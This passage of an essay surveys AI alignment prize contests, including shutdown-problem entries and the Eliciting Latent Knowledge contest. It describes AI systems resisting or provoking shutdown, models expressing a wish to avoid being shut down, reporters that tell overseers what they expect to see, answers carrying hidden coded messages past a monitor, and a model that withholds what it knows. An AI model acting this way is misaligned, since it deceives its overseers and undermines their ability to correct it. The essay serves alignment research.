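Turner is the best example of someone Christiano might have missed. While working on computational molecule design and finishing coursework, Turner spent five to ten hours a week on a method called whitelisting, in which an AI system may change the world only in ways that appear on an approved list. One flaw was "clinginess", where the system would try to stop everyone else from making changes too. Turner's work on whitelisting and clinginess won $2,500 in the third round. The idea that won the fourth round, attainable utility preservation, discourages an AI system from changing how well it could pursue other goals. Turner and colleagues published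 a version at a conference on AI and ethics in 2020.

### Why the prize stopped

*Announcement* reports that Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation kept falling, even though the average payout per entry had risen from less than $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last. Slepnev, who suggested stopping, doubted that anyone would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. Slepnev thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but the prize had little of it and would lose more as entries declined. Ten times the money might have helped, but Slepnev expected it to attract mostly bad entries. Slepnev also said that a project without growth was no fun to run.

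Several readers gave a different reason. They had seen that the winning entries were polished work by professionals and concluded that they had no chance. Prizes are supposed to discourage weak entrants, but newcomers to alignment theory may not know whether they are weak, and Turner might have looked like a weak entrant in 2017.

One commenter thought the organisers had stopped too soon, arguing that researchers will not spend six months developing an idea unless they trust that the prize will still exist at the end, so sponsors should promise several rounds in advance. The organisers never tested this, because they promised only one more round each time. Nobody tested Slepnev's guess about money at the time either, although the 2022 ELK prize drew 197 entries and, according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, paid out $274,000. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within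 a month. Readers posted reminders, and one who later searched for the write-up couldn't find it.

### Paying to have one's mind changed

Christiano ran another experiment with a narrower question in March 2018. *Prize for probable problems* offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification, Christiano's favoured approach to alignment, was doomed. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Developers train a new assistant to match the group's answers, then give copies of it to the person and repeat. Christiano wanted to hear about fatal flaws early, while it was still easy to change or abandon the approach.

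In July 2019, Stuart Armstrong asked for good questions to put to an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. LessWrong's *Bounties (closed)* lists the contest, which offered $1,000. Such a system might still manipulate people through its answers, so Armstrong had proposed two safer designs. One answers as if nobody will ever read the answer, and the other can transmit only a small amount of information. Both designs rule out many useful questions, so their value depends on how many good ones are left, which no theorem can settle. A crowd might think of questions that a lone researcher would miss.

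The Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered far more money through its AI Worldview Prize. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI, announced the prize in September 2022. The fund published its probabilities for three claims about AI and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis persuaded it to move one of those probabilities past a set threshold. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could transform the economy as much as cheap software able to do any human job.

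| Claim | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Someone develops AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

A shift from 15 to 35 percent requires evidence about three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A shift from 15 to 75 percent requires evidence 17 times as likely. Beckstead also announced awards of $200,000 for a new standard reference or a standard critique on any of the three questions, and $15,000 to $50,000 for other useful entries.

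The prize had exact thresholds, like a bounty, but they applied to the fund's own beliefs (strictly speaking, the table gave Beckstead's), which only the fund could report. The large prizes depended on persuading the judges, so a clever but mistaken argument could earn $1.5 million, and a correct one that didn't persuade them would not earn a large prize. Nobody would know for decades which arguments were correct. If 15 percent was already about right, careful research would confirm it and could win at most the $200,000 for a standard reference.

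The fund had good reason to pay for changes in its own views. It wanted to know whether to redirect hundreds of millions of dollars, and an argument could affect that decision only by persuading the people who controlled the money. Beckstead conceded that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions on AI risk would admit a mistake. As a check, a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, would read some of the popular entries. If they thought the fund had wrongly denied an entry one of the largest prizes, its author could get $200,000, much less than the fund would have paid for changing its own mind.

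Readers of Beckstead's announcement found gaps in the list of beliefs. The fund had said it might be right about the importance of AI but focusing on the wrong parts of the problem. One reader pointed out that proving this would not qualify for a prize. The fund agreed and explained that it had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly. The same reader thought it would be easier to change the fund's estimate of what solving alignment would cost. A tenfold change in that estimate would affect the fund's priorities as much as moving the risk from 15 to 1.5 percent.

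Another reader complained that entrants could not tell why the fund held its views. Beckstead had sketched some reasons, but not in enough detail for an outsider to find their weaknesses. The reader feared that entrants would attack arguments the fund did not rely on, and that the fund would then take the unclaimed $1.5 million as evidence that its views were right.

### When the sponsor fails first

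The prize was due to stay open until 23 December 2022. On 10 November, as FTX collapsed, the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had already committed to. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the resignations the next day. Beckstead later added a note to the prize announcement saying that payment seemed very unlikely.

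In *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*, an entrant who had spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned another five asked whether another funder would replace the prize money. Someone replying to a similar question, *Question just to double-check*, asked why prize entrants should take priority over others the fund owed money to. Many people with promised grants had projects at least as good as the entrants'.

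The grant holders were in serious trouble too, but a researcher paid monthly risks less unpaid work than a prize entrant, who does all the work before any money is due. The Future Fund's entrants also had no firm claim to payment, because the rules left every award to the fund's discretion.

Even a small risk that the sponsor will collapse before paying can deter researchers. In the worked example with ten researchers, each of the two strong researchers expected to win $51,200 on average for $50,000 of effort. A 3 percent risk of collapse would reduce that to about $49,700, and one of the two would drop out. A sponsor can remove most of the risk by placing the money with a third party before the contest opens, which would be especially worthwhile for the multimillion-dollar prizes that people have since proposed.

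### Open Philanthropy's replacement

Open Philanthropy (2022) soon promised its own contest for early 2023, so that entrants' work would not be wasted. The contest accepted anything first published after 23 September 2022. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) asked for essays on how likely AGI was by 2043 and how likely an existential catastrophe was if AGI arrived by 2070. Both questions were close to the Future Fund's. The six prizes totaled $225,000, and the largest were worth $50,000, a thirtieth of the Future Fund's largest prizes.

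The new contest had no thresholds. According to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked at how well an essay uncovered or clarified considerations that changed a judge's beliefs. An essay could therefore win by clarifying the debate, even if it didn't move any probability very far. The judges' initial estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent for AGI by 2043 and from about 5 to 50 percent for catastrophe, so an essay arguing for 20 percent would have raised some judges' estimates and lowered others'.

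The contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed these six:

| Winner | Prize | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment |
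| David Wheaton | $37,500 | AI systems have a less than 1 percent chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk of an AI takeover |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view |
| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Taking uncertainty about each step seriously lowers the estimate of AI risk |

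Open Philanthropy made the largest award, $75,000, outside the contest. It went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a completed 2022 tournament on existential risks. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute.

In the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement, Schukraft said that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". Mowshowitz, now a critic rather than an organiser, complained that outsiders could not tell which arguments the judges had liked. Some essays had won for arguing clearly for conclusions that the judges rejected, and the announcement did not say which. Mowshowitz therefore expected nearly all the effort on both sides to be wasted.

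Much of the dispute was about the essay on financial markets. It argued that people who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer high interest rates. Because real interest rates were low, the essay concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI. Critics replied that everybody already knew this, and that the difficult question was whether investors were right. One critic also doubted the mechanism, since people might save more to profit from AI. Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal when the essay first appeared and regretted not entering it in the contest.

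Some commenters objected to how Bates's essay averaged different estimates of risk. If three equally credible forecasts put the chance of disaster at 1, 10 and 80 percent, the ordinary average is about 30 percent. Bates's method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 14 percent. These commenters considered it a way to get a lower number without any new information. Another commenter defended geometric averaging, which has a good record with forecasts, but thought Bates was wrong to treat the steps towards disaster as independent.

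Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* records $225,000 in prizes awarded in August 2023. Cohen wrote an updated version of the winning essay with Marcus Hutter, and Halperin and colleagues developed theirs into an economics paper. Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

### The Alignment Awards

The worldview contests paid for opinions about how dangerous AI is. AI Alignment Awards, which opened in late 2022 with support from Open Philanthropy, asked for progress on two technical problems. Open Philanthropy recorded a grant of $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

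Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, researchers trained a system to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system skilfully ran to the right and ignored it. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in training, so the system had not been taught to distinguish them.

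The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The obvious designs fail because an agent usually achieves more of its goal by staying on, and if designers reward it for shutting down, it may try to get someone to press the button. Researchers call an agent that accepts such correction "corrigible".

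Anyone could enter, and the organisers mainly hoped to attract people who had never worked on alignment. They asked for about 500 words and allowed supporting material. The top prize was $100,000, though they expected most prizes to be between $1,000 and $20,000. An early version of the official rules had three judging criteria, none of which required a proposal to work: explaining how it addressed a core problem (half the marks), understanding the problem (a quarter) and explaining the proposal's limitations (a quarter).

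AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions. Four junior researchers judged the first round, and Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth judged the second. The seven main winners, announced in July 2023, shared $61,000.

The three winners on goal misgeneralization had suggestive but unfinished ideas. Thane Ruthenis ($11,000) proposed a mathematical account of why training instils goals that only correlate with the intended one. Wentworth praised the understanding behind the proposal but said the proposal itself was not particularly promising, as Ruthenis recognised. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa ($6,000) suggested explaining an agent's behaviour through a series of increasingly simple circuits, the last small enough to check completely. Paul de Font-Reaulx ($5,000) argued that people can predict one another's preferences because they value some things as means to other things, and that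 an AI system could learn to use the same structure. Wentworth found this idea new and interesting but said it had little technical development.

The entries on the shutdown problem included more finished mathematics. Maximilian Snyder ($11,000) proved that no agent can satisfy two attractive conditions without having circular preferences. The first is that when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score. The second is that the agent prefers an action that scores higher both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, even if the two actions' chances of shutdown differ. An agent that meets the second condition never gives up any of its score to influence the shutdown button.

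Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions. Here is one set of numbers that produces the contradiction:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A scores one point more in either case. It must prefer B to C, because both have a 10 percent chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected score. By the same reasoning, it must prefer C to D, and D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so any solution to the shutdown problem has to give up at least one of the conditions.

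Anyone can check this by hand, so a bounty on the question would not have needed a panel of judges. But someone had to think of the question first, as with utility indifference, and a judged award could also pay Snyder for that.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems and a proposed solution. Roughly, the theorems imply that, under certain assumptions, a more useful agent will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. Thornley examined the assumptions and suggested dropping completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them.

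People often seem to violate completeness. Someone torn between careers in law and music may still be torn after the law firm adds $100 to the salary, whereas someone exactly indifferent would then choose law. Thornley wanted agents to be torn in this way between any two futures in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent would have no reason to give up anything to move shutdown from one time to another. To train it, developers would put the agent in the same situation repeatedly and reward it for choosing evenly among the shutdown times.

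Thornley admitted that the agent might lose this pattern of preferences as it became more capable. Soares called the entry a great start but wanted it much shorter. Thornley has since published the theorems in the journal *Philosophical Studies* and, with colleagues, used a reward of this kind to train simple agents in small simulated worlds.

The other two shutdown prizes were worth $6,000 each. Elliot Nelson proposed making shutdown attractive to an agent that is unsure of its true goal, since its overseers could correct its beliefs before switching it on again. Ethan Perez and three colleagues won for a paper that used language models to write tests of other language models. They found, among other things, that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. They had already released the paper in December 2022, so the contest probably had little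 to do with their writing it. Perez had advised the organisers, and only the three colleagues received money.

Ryan Carey questioned the contest's target. In a comment on Akash (2023), *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, he wrote that corrigibility was not quite what a safety guarantee requires. Carey had won $2,500 for work on corrigibility in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. He was about to present a paper proposing a different property, "shutdown instructability", which begins with the agent obeying an instruction to shut down.

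### Who should judge

Before any entries came in, readers of the AI Alignment Awards announcement objected to the panel. One reader, Jan, quickly counted the judges' publications and found only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among the four people then listed. Jan expected the judges to do a good job, but worried that an outside researcher might conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars and could not find one senior machine learning scientist who took its ideas seriously.

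Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher, agreed. He said that large prizes awarded on subjective criteria by judges from a small, insular community would look "pretty fishy" to established scientists, even if every decision was fair. He thought the damage to the field's reputation could cancel out much of the benefit of any good work.

The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who could evaluate the entries. Few researchers had thought hard about either problem, and two of the judges, Soares and Lauro Langosco, were lead authors on early papers about them. Several machine learning researchers had seen the plans without calling them extremely weird, and the contest was not mainly for established scientists anyway. The organisers agreed that measurable criteria and a more diverse panel would be better, other things being equal, but said that nobody had yet stated these problems precisely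 enough to measure progress on them.

Jan was not convinced, and guessed that more than 60 percent of the people in Jan's lab would react badly to seeing the list of judges. The organisers' choice was defensible for a contest meant to find newcomers, but it would have been a poor way to persuade a sceptical professor to work on the shutdown problem.

Bowman was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with more measurable criteria that offered money for tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger. Entrants submitted a dataset and plots showing how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it, so anyone could see whether performance fell as the models grew. The organisers still had to judge whether a task was important, and *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes prizes of $5,000 to $100,000 that depended on both the strength and the importance of the results. Bowman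 claimed only that the clearer rubric, larger panel and outside reviewers partly dealt with the problem.

A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility raised a more basic disagreement. The researcher volunteered to join the panel, and associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment needs a scientific revolution, which would put more modest proposals at a disadvantage. He or she also thought that published work, some of it with mathematical proofs, had already solved most of the technical side of corrigibility, leaving the policy problem of making companies use the methods. The contest offered nothing for that. The researcher blamed a paper with Soares as lead author for the "myth" that corrigibility is extremely hard.

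## The 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge

In early 2022, before AI Alignment Awards opened, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest with a more definite standard for winning. The Center was about a year old and consisted of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. It wanted a solution to Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, but it promised at least $5,000 for any proposal that overcame every objection it had published so far, even if the proposal didn't solve the problem.

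### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained the problem with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the building has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs a video of what the camera would show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating.

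Many of these actions are too complicated for a person to follow. One sequence might trap a robber, while another might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake. Both end with a video of a diamond on a pedestal, so the owner would approve of both. But the predictor could hardly get the second video right without somehow representing the swap. Its internal state therefore contains latent knowledge, in this case a fact that the owner would want to know but that the video doesn't show.

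The natural remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering it attempted would be obvious. They would then hope that the reporter kept giving true answers in cases that people can't follow.

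The problem is that two very different reporters would do perfectly in training. One, a direct translator, converts the predictor's model of events into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and answers accordingly. The other, a human simulator, answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
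|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a quiet night | On the pedestal | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: a robber visibly carries it off | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| Training: a robber clumsily covers the camera | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| After training: a robber leaves a perfect fake | Gone | "No" | "Yes" |

More training cases like the first three would not help, because both reporters would get them all right. Cases that people label wrongly make things worse, because the simulator copies the mistake and scores better than the translator.

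### Builder and breaker

Christiano and Xu structured their research as a game with two roles. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter. A breaker then describes a possible world in which the training fails, including how the predictor works, how people reason and which bad reporter the training would produce. The builder can reply that this world makes no sense, or that the training would still produce an honest reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new proposal.

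The breaker must describe a clear-cut failure, but doesn't have to show that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues required that the model understand the question, know the right answer, and give one that is plainly wrong. Suppose the predictor predicts that the camera will show a fake, and can predict how people would use the words "diamond" and "in the room". The breaker wins if the reporter then answers that the real diamond is in the room.

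One reader of the contest announcement soon suggested attaching a chip to the diamond that would send a cryptographically signed signal while the diamond was safe. Another replied that a thief could leave the chip behind, or cut off the bit of diamond it was attached to and take the rest. The Center wanted a method that would work even when nobody could prevent tampering with the sensors, so it was not looking for better sensors.

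Christiano and colleagues had played several harder rounds in their report. In one, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will notice nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while the direct translator gets it right. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter does as well as the translator in training, but it will miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

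The builder can then propose that AI assistants teach people the missing physics. The breaker responds that this may take too much computing power. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that needed only slightly more computing power than training the same system without it, since developers using a much more demanding method might lose out to less careful ones. But training a model to predict how proteins fold could take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could then exploit facts that the assistants couldn't teach the people labelling its training data without using much more computing power.

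The underlying difficulty is ontology mismatch, meaning the predictor and the person divide the world into different concepts. If a predictor reasons in terms of atoms, a translator has to work out which atoms make up the diamond. A program that does this could be long and need a lot of computing, while one that simulates what a person would believe could be short and fast. Developers who try to discourage dishonesty by rewarding simple or fast reporters could therefore end up with the human simulator.

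Christiano and colleagues focused on the worst case because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI would fail soon after AI passed that level, leaving no time to find another. This focus also let them reject an idea without waiting for an experiment, but it meant rejecting ideas that would probably work. One contest participant later argued that it would be more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduced the chance of disaster. That seems right for deciding what AI developers should use, but it would have been a poor rule for a contest because nobody could have calculated the reductions.

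### One more move

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a world in which earlier methods failed. For example, translating between the predictor's concepts and the person's could be arbitrarily complicated. The reporter might predict what a person would believe before it could determine the truth. There might also be no action that would reveal tampering after it had happened. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some were impossible or inconsistent. If the judges could defeat an entry only by adding a new feature to the world, the entry won at least $5,000.

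This rule rewarded partial progress, which an ordinary bounty does not. The Center had written down how far it had got and paid people for getting one step further. Entrants could also test an idea against the Center's list before submitting it, whereas the essay contests had given them no comparable way to check their work.

The list could grow during the contest. If several people sent in similar ideas, the Center could publish the idea with a counterexample, which later entries would also have to address. This kept the Center from paying for the same idea indefinitely, but anyone who worked slowly risked having a counterexample to their idea published before they submitted it.

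The Center offered a $50,000 prize for a proposal that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or required a new idea to break. It offered intermediate prizes for promising ideas it already knew, new counterexamples and other useful clarifications. The later AI Alignment Awards had a maximum prize of $100,000, which the Center's rules did not include. The Center made all awards at its discretion and warned entrants that the rules were not fully precise. The contest was therefore a judged award, but the judges had committed to a threshold.

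The Center also gave prizes to four people who had made proposals before the contest began. David Dalrymple received $5,000, Ramana Kumar $3,000, John Maxwell $2,000 and Yonadav Shavit $1,000. The Center had published counterexamples to several early proposals and added the relevant ones to the list. One recipient, who had been on LessWrong for about a month, said the award made them want to try harder.

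The Center first planned to judge entries until the end of January, but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many it received. A reader replied that this made them much more hesitant to enter, because they might spend a lot of time on an entry only to find the contest closed. The Center eventually set the deadline at 15 February.

### What people proposed

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorted about 90 percent of the submissions into families and gave a counterexample to each.

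If a safe diamond and a fake left by a thief produce the same video, a human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, but a direct translator does not. Several entrants therefore suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. However, a simulator can vary its answers at random. If a person watching the video would put the chance of theft at 10 percent, the simulator can use details of the predictor's state as a source of randomness and report a theft one time in ten. Its answers then vary enough to earn the reward, but they don't depend on what happened. This counterexample was already on the list, so the best proposals of this kind received only honourable mentions, worth $1,000 each.

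The most popular winning strategy was to reward the reporter only for answers that help a second AI model with some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state. The better the second model does, the more reward the reporter gets. True answers should help because they describe the events that the predictor is tracking, while random answers should be hard for the second model to use.

The first counterexample is a private code. A reporter could pass on information through the way it phrases an answer. If the developers allow only "yes" and "no", it could encode the information in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 20 such questions, and the true answer to each is independently "no" with 90% probability. Twenty true answers would carry only about nine bits of information, while made-up answers could carry 20, so training would favour the code over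 the truth.

The Center thought that codes like this were almost always possible, so a proposal that one could defeat earned only an honourable mention. Better versions limited the possible wordings and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To break them, a reporter has to hide its message in a false but consistent story about the world. The story could concern things that no camera can see, such as events on the dark side of the moon, which was the Center's example. Developers could avoid irrelevant questions like that, but a reporter could still invent many details about tampering itself, because the video can't show how it happened or even whether it did. The breaker has to assume that a reporter could find such stories efficiently, which is not clear. The Center considered this extra assumption substantial enough to award the proposals prizes.

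Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, is the only winner listed under a second strategy, continuity. Suppose a robber tries to cover the camera with a screen showing a film of the untouched room. The first attempt takes one second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The camera catches the ninth attempt, which takes about four milliseconds, but the tenth takes about two and happens entirely between two frames. The theft has barely changed, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Developers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only slightly.

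The penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state, but this may be misleading. A predictor might store its beliefs as a list of sentences, where adding the word "not" barely alters the list but describes a very different world. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply in response to a small internal change. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother description might not help either, since a slight change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change where it is a few seconds later.

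A third strategy resembles a common hope among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because lying would be a bigger change. Developers train a series of predictors, each slightly better than the last and with its own reporter, instead of training one reporter for a very powerful predictor. They penalise large changes from one reporter to the next. For a weak predictor, honest translation may be the easiest way to answer questions. If each improvement then takes 50 lines of new translation code, while switching to simulating a person would take 1,000, the penalty favours the honest reporter at every step.

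This fails if the predictor acquires a completely new way of thinking. The Center illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A predictor can work cell by cell or follow "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no sensible halfway point between the two methods. A predictor could adopt the new method gradually, by giving it a small weight in an average, but an honest reporter would need the whole new translation at once. If that translation takes 5,000 lines, adding the human simulator takes fewer. The likely result is a reporter that tells the truth about some of what the predictor knows and simulates a person for the rest.

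The other winning strategies relied on differences in what each reporter needs to know:

| Strategy | Why it might favour honesty | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the reporter for using many parts of the predictor's state | A simulator needs the predicted video, while a translator may need only the parts that track the diamond | Sometimes it takes fewer parts to work out what a person will believe than to work out the truth |
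| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter reads it | Compression could remove the details needed to guess what a person would believe | The compressor could itself simulate a person and keep only that person's beliefs |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then check that the other answers still make sense | An honest answer should be connected to its causes and effects | The reporter could treat a small alteration as a signal to simulate a person answering a "what if" question |

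### What the money bought

The Alignment Research Center judged entries in two batches. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covered the 30 proposals that 25 people submitted before 14 January. It announced $70,000 for eight people but lists only seven different names, with Jacob Hilton's appearing twice. By the end, the Center had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, which averaged about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions.

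Nobody won a $50,000 prize. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 25 forecasters had put the chance of such an award at 31 percent (*Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?*, 2022).

The contest attracted far more entries than the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, even though it paid less per entry on average ($1,400 versus $2,000). The higher maximum prize, the clearer task, the Center's reputation and the offer of feedback may each have helped. Anyone could email a rough outline, and the judges would say whether it was likely to qualify if they had time.

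The best account of what it took to write a prizewinning entry comes from Holden Karnofsky, who would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the Center's board. He had almost no formal technical education, though he had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety, including with Christiano. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, about half of it before he had anything that looked likely to qualify. The prize would have worked out at $500 to $750 an hour. But he was not excited about his proposals as progress on alignment. He had entered to understand the report well enough to argue with its details, and he thought he had succeeded.

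The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center, and some contained ideas, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. However, most explored approaches it had already considered, and the entries converged more than it had expected. Its list of winning strategies names 29 individuals or teams, counting Karnofsky twice, and 16 of them appear under the idea of making the reporter useful to another AI. For a funder buying ideas, the sixteenth version of an idea is worth much less than the first. The convergence may still have been informative, because it suggested that the Center had not overlooked an easy solution, but it is weaker evidence because many entrants discussed their ideas with each other.

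The repetition mattered less if the Center was looking for people to hire, because an employer can interview all 16 people who reach the same clever idea. When the contest opened, Karnofsky wrote that it existed mostly to find potential hires. The Center worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

The Center used the entries to find out which entrants were good, so that it could offer some of them jobs. This is almost the reverse of Wright's case for prizes, which is that they spare the funder from finding out who is good. The Center learned more from the entries than it would have from ordinary applications, since each entrant had done a small piece of the actual job. Hilton later joined the Center, though he might have done so without the contest.

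Some of the winners were already known in the field. Christiano and colleagues had already thanked Carl Shulman for discussions of their report, and Abram Demski had shared a top award in the AI Alignment Prize in 2018. But Thane Ruthenis won an ELK prize before winning $11,000 from AI Alignment Awards.

The contest also brought people into the field who never worked for the Center. A participant who had just moved to Berkeley recalled weekend retreats about ELK and guessed that at least 100 people, and quite plausibly more than 500, had engaged with it. A friend they invited to work on ELK stayed in Berkeley and later did safety research at Anthropic. But the participant found many people confused about how solving ELK would fit into a wider plan for safe AI, and was sympathetic to the worry that newcomers had done less independent thinking because everyone was working on the same puzzle.

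### Sharing the credit

Prizes can discourage people from sharing unfinished ideas, since somebody else might turn them into a winning entry. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple tried to address this by suggesting that a quarter of his retroactive prize, or $1,250, go to Scott Viteri, whose earlier comment had helped inspire the winning proposal. Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to think of the proposal without Viteri's comment.

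The calculation used the Shapley value, which divides a reward according to what each person adds, averaged over every order in which they could have arrived. If Viteri comes first, the comment adds nothing, because it produces no proposal on its own. If Viteri comes second, the comment raises the chance of a proposal from 50 to 100 percent, so it adds half the value, and the average over the two orders is a quarter.

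Dalrymple believed the Center had made the transfer. This appealing solution depended on a winner volunteering to give up money and honestly guessing what they would otherwise have thought of. With a much larger prize, or several people claiming to have inspired the winner, the same calculation could easily start a dispute. Viteri did not lose out, and also won $10,000 in the first round for a full proposal.

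### The work of judging

The judges had to find a counterexample to each proposal and then decide whether that counterexample was new. For one group of proposals, which penalised reporters for using many parts of the predictor's state, the Center found a counterexample that was technically different from one in its report but had the same structure. The Center thought it was ambiguous whether these proposals deserved prizes. Most of them included other ingredients that required a more complicated counterexample, so the judges could avoid the question. They could not avoid it for private codes, where the choice between $1,000 and at least $5,000 depended on whether the breaker needed a "substantive" extra assumption.

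The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made mistakes it lacked the time to correct. It also warned that failing to win did not consistently mean a proposal had little value.

Even at an hour per proposal, 197 proposals would take one person nearly five working weeks, not counting emails and questions. Few people outside the Center could have done the judging, because it meant inventing counterexamples, which was the Center's own research. Recognising a full solution would have been harder still, but the judges didn't have to do that. A counterexample shows that a proposal fails in the worst case, but when judges can't find one, the proposal may be sound or they may not have thought hard enough. If the Center had offered a bounty only for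 solving ELK, it could never have been certain that a proposal qualified.

### ELK since the contest

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it was hard. The worst-case problem is still open in 2026. After the contest, the Center turned to the question of how to make precise the presumption of independence, the habit of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. It described this question as central to its approach to ELK. This work took a different direction from the winning proposals and led to the Center's later prize for matrix completion and its 2026 contest on estimating neural network outputs.

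Others studied ELK experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project at EleutherAI, a research group. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used linear probes, which are simple formulas for reading information from a model's internal activity, and could usually recover what the model knew even when its answer was wrong, especially from the middle layers of the network. This is encouraging for practical work, but the models had learned to give wrong answers to questions that people understood. The experiment did not test the case that worried the Center, where the model's concepts are unlike any human's.

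Researchers were still building more demanding tests in 2026. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces a model that withholds latent knowledge, which none of the elicitation methods its creators tried could extract.

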